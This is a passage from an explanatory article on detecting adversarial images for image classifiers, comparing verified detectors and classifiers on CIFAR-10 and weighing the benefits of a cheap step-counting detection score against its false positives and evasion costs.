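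Tramèr compares a verified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021) with a verified classifier by Zhang and colleagues (2020), both on CIFAR-10. The detector had a proven robust accuracy of 37% at 8/255, and the classifier had 39% at 4/255. When both budgets doubled, the detector had 32% and the classifier had 33%. These similar results fit the theorem, but Tramèr points out that more computing clearly helps with verification, so the comparison is less informative than it is for untested claims.

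The proven figures are much lower than the 80% or 90% that designers often report from experiments, partly because the proofs use loose bounds and partly because the attacks in experiments miss some images that evade detection. Zhao and colleagues chose to count attack steps because verification was too slow for large networks. Even CLEVER, which statistically estimates an image's distance from the decision boundary without proving it, took them about 1,150 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on one graphics processor.

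### What a cheap score can still do

A score that an informed attacker can evade may still catch people who run a downloaded attack unchanged. On ImageNet, Zhao and colleagues' step counter, using an iterated FGSM attack, needed an average of one query to the classifier for adversarial images and four for clean ones. It caught 95.2% of images from four standard attacks and wrongly rejected 10.4% of clean ones. One of the four was DeepFool, which MagNet and feature squeezing almost always missed in Puccetti and colleagues' tests. The false-positive rate is too high for most services when attacks are rare, but the result shows that a few steps of computation can reveal an attack that pixel distances miss.

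A score can also make evasion harder. MagNet raised the distortion an attacker needed by up to half, and raising $\kappa$ to 6 to evade the step counter doubled it on CIFAR-10. The extra distortion may not protect much, because the doubled distance of 0.82 corresponds to a PSNR of about 37 dB, similar to that of a photograph saved at JPEG quality 90. Evasion can take more computing time as well. Tramèr and colleagues' first attack on Hu and colleagues' detector needed several minutes per image, but a better search made it faster, and they published the code.

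An operator who expects informed attackers can compare these benefits with the accuracy lost by using a robust classifier. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's review is 5.9 percentage points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary classifier. A detector set to a 5% false-positive rate causes a similar loss, because it rejects 5% of clean images. A detection score that takes little compute is therefore easier to justify at a much stricter threshold, where it catches fewer attacks but adds little to the classifier's errors.
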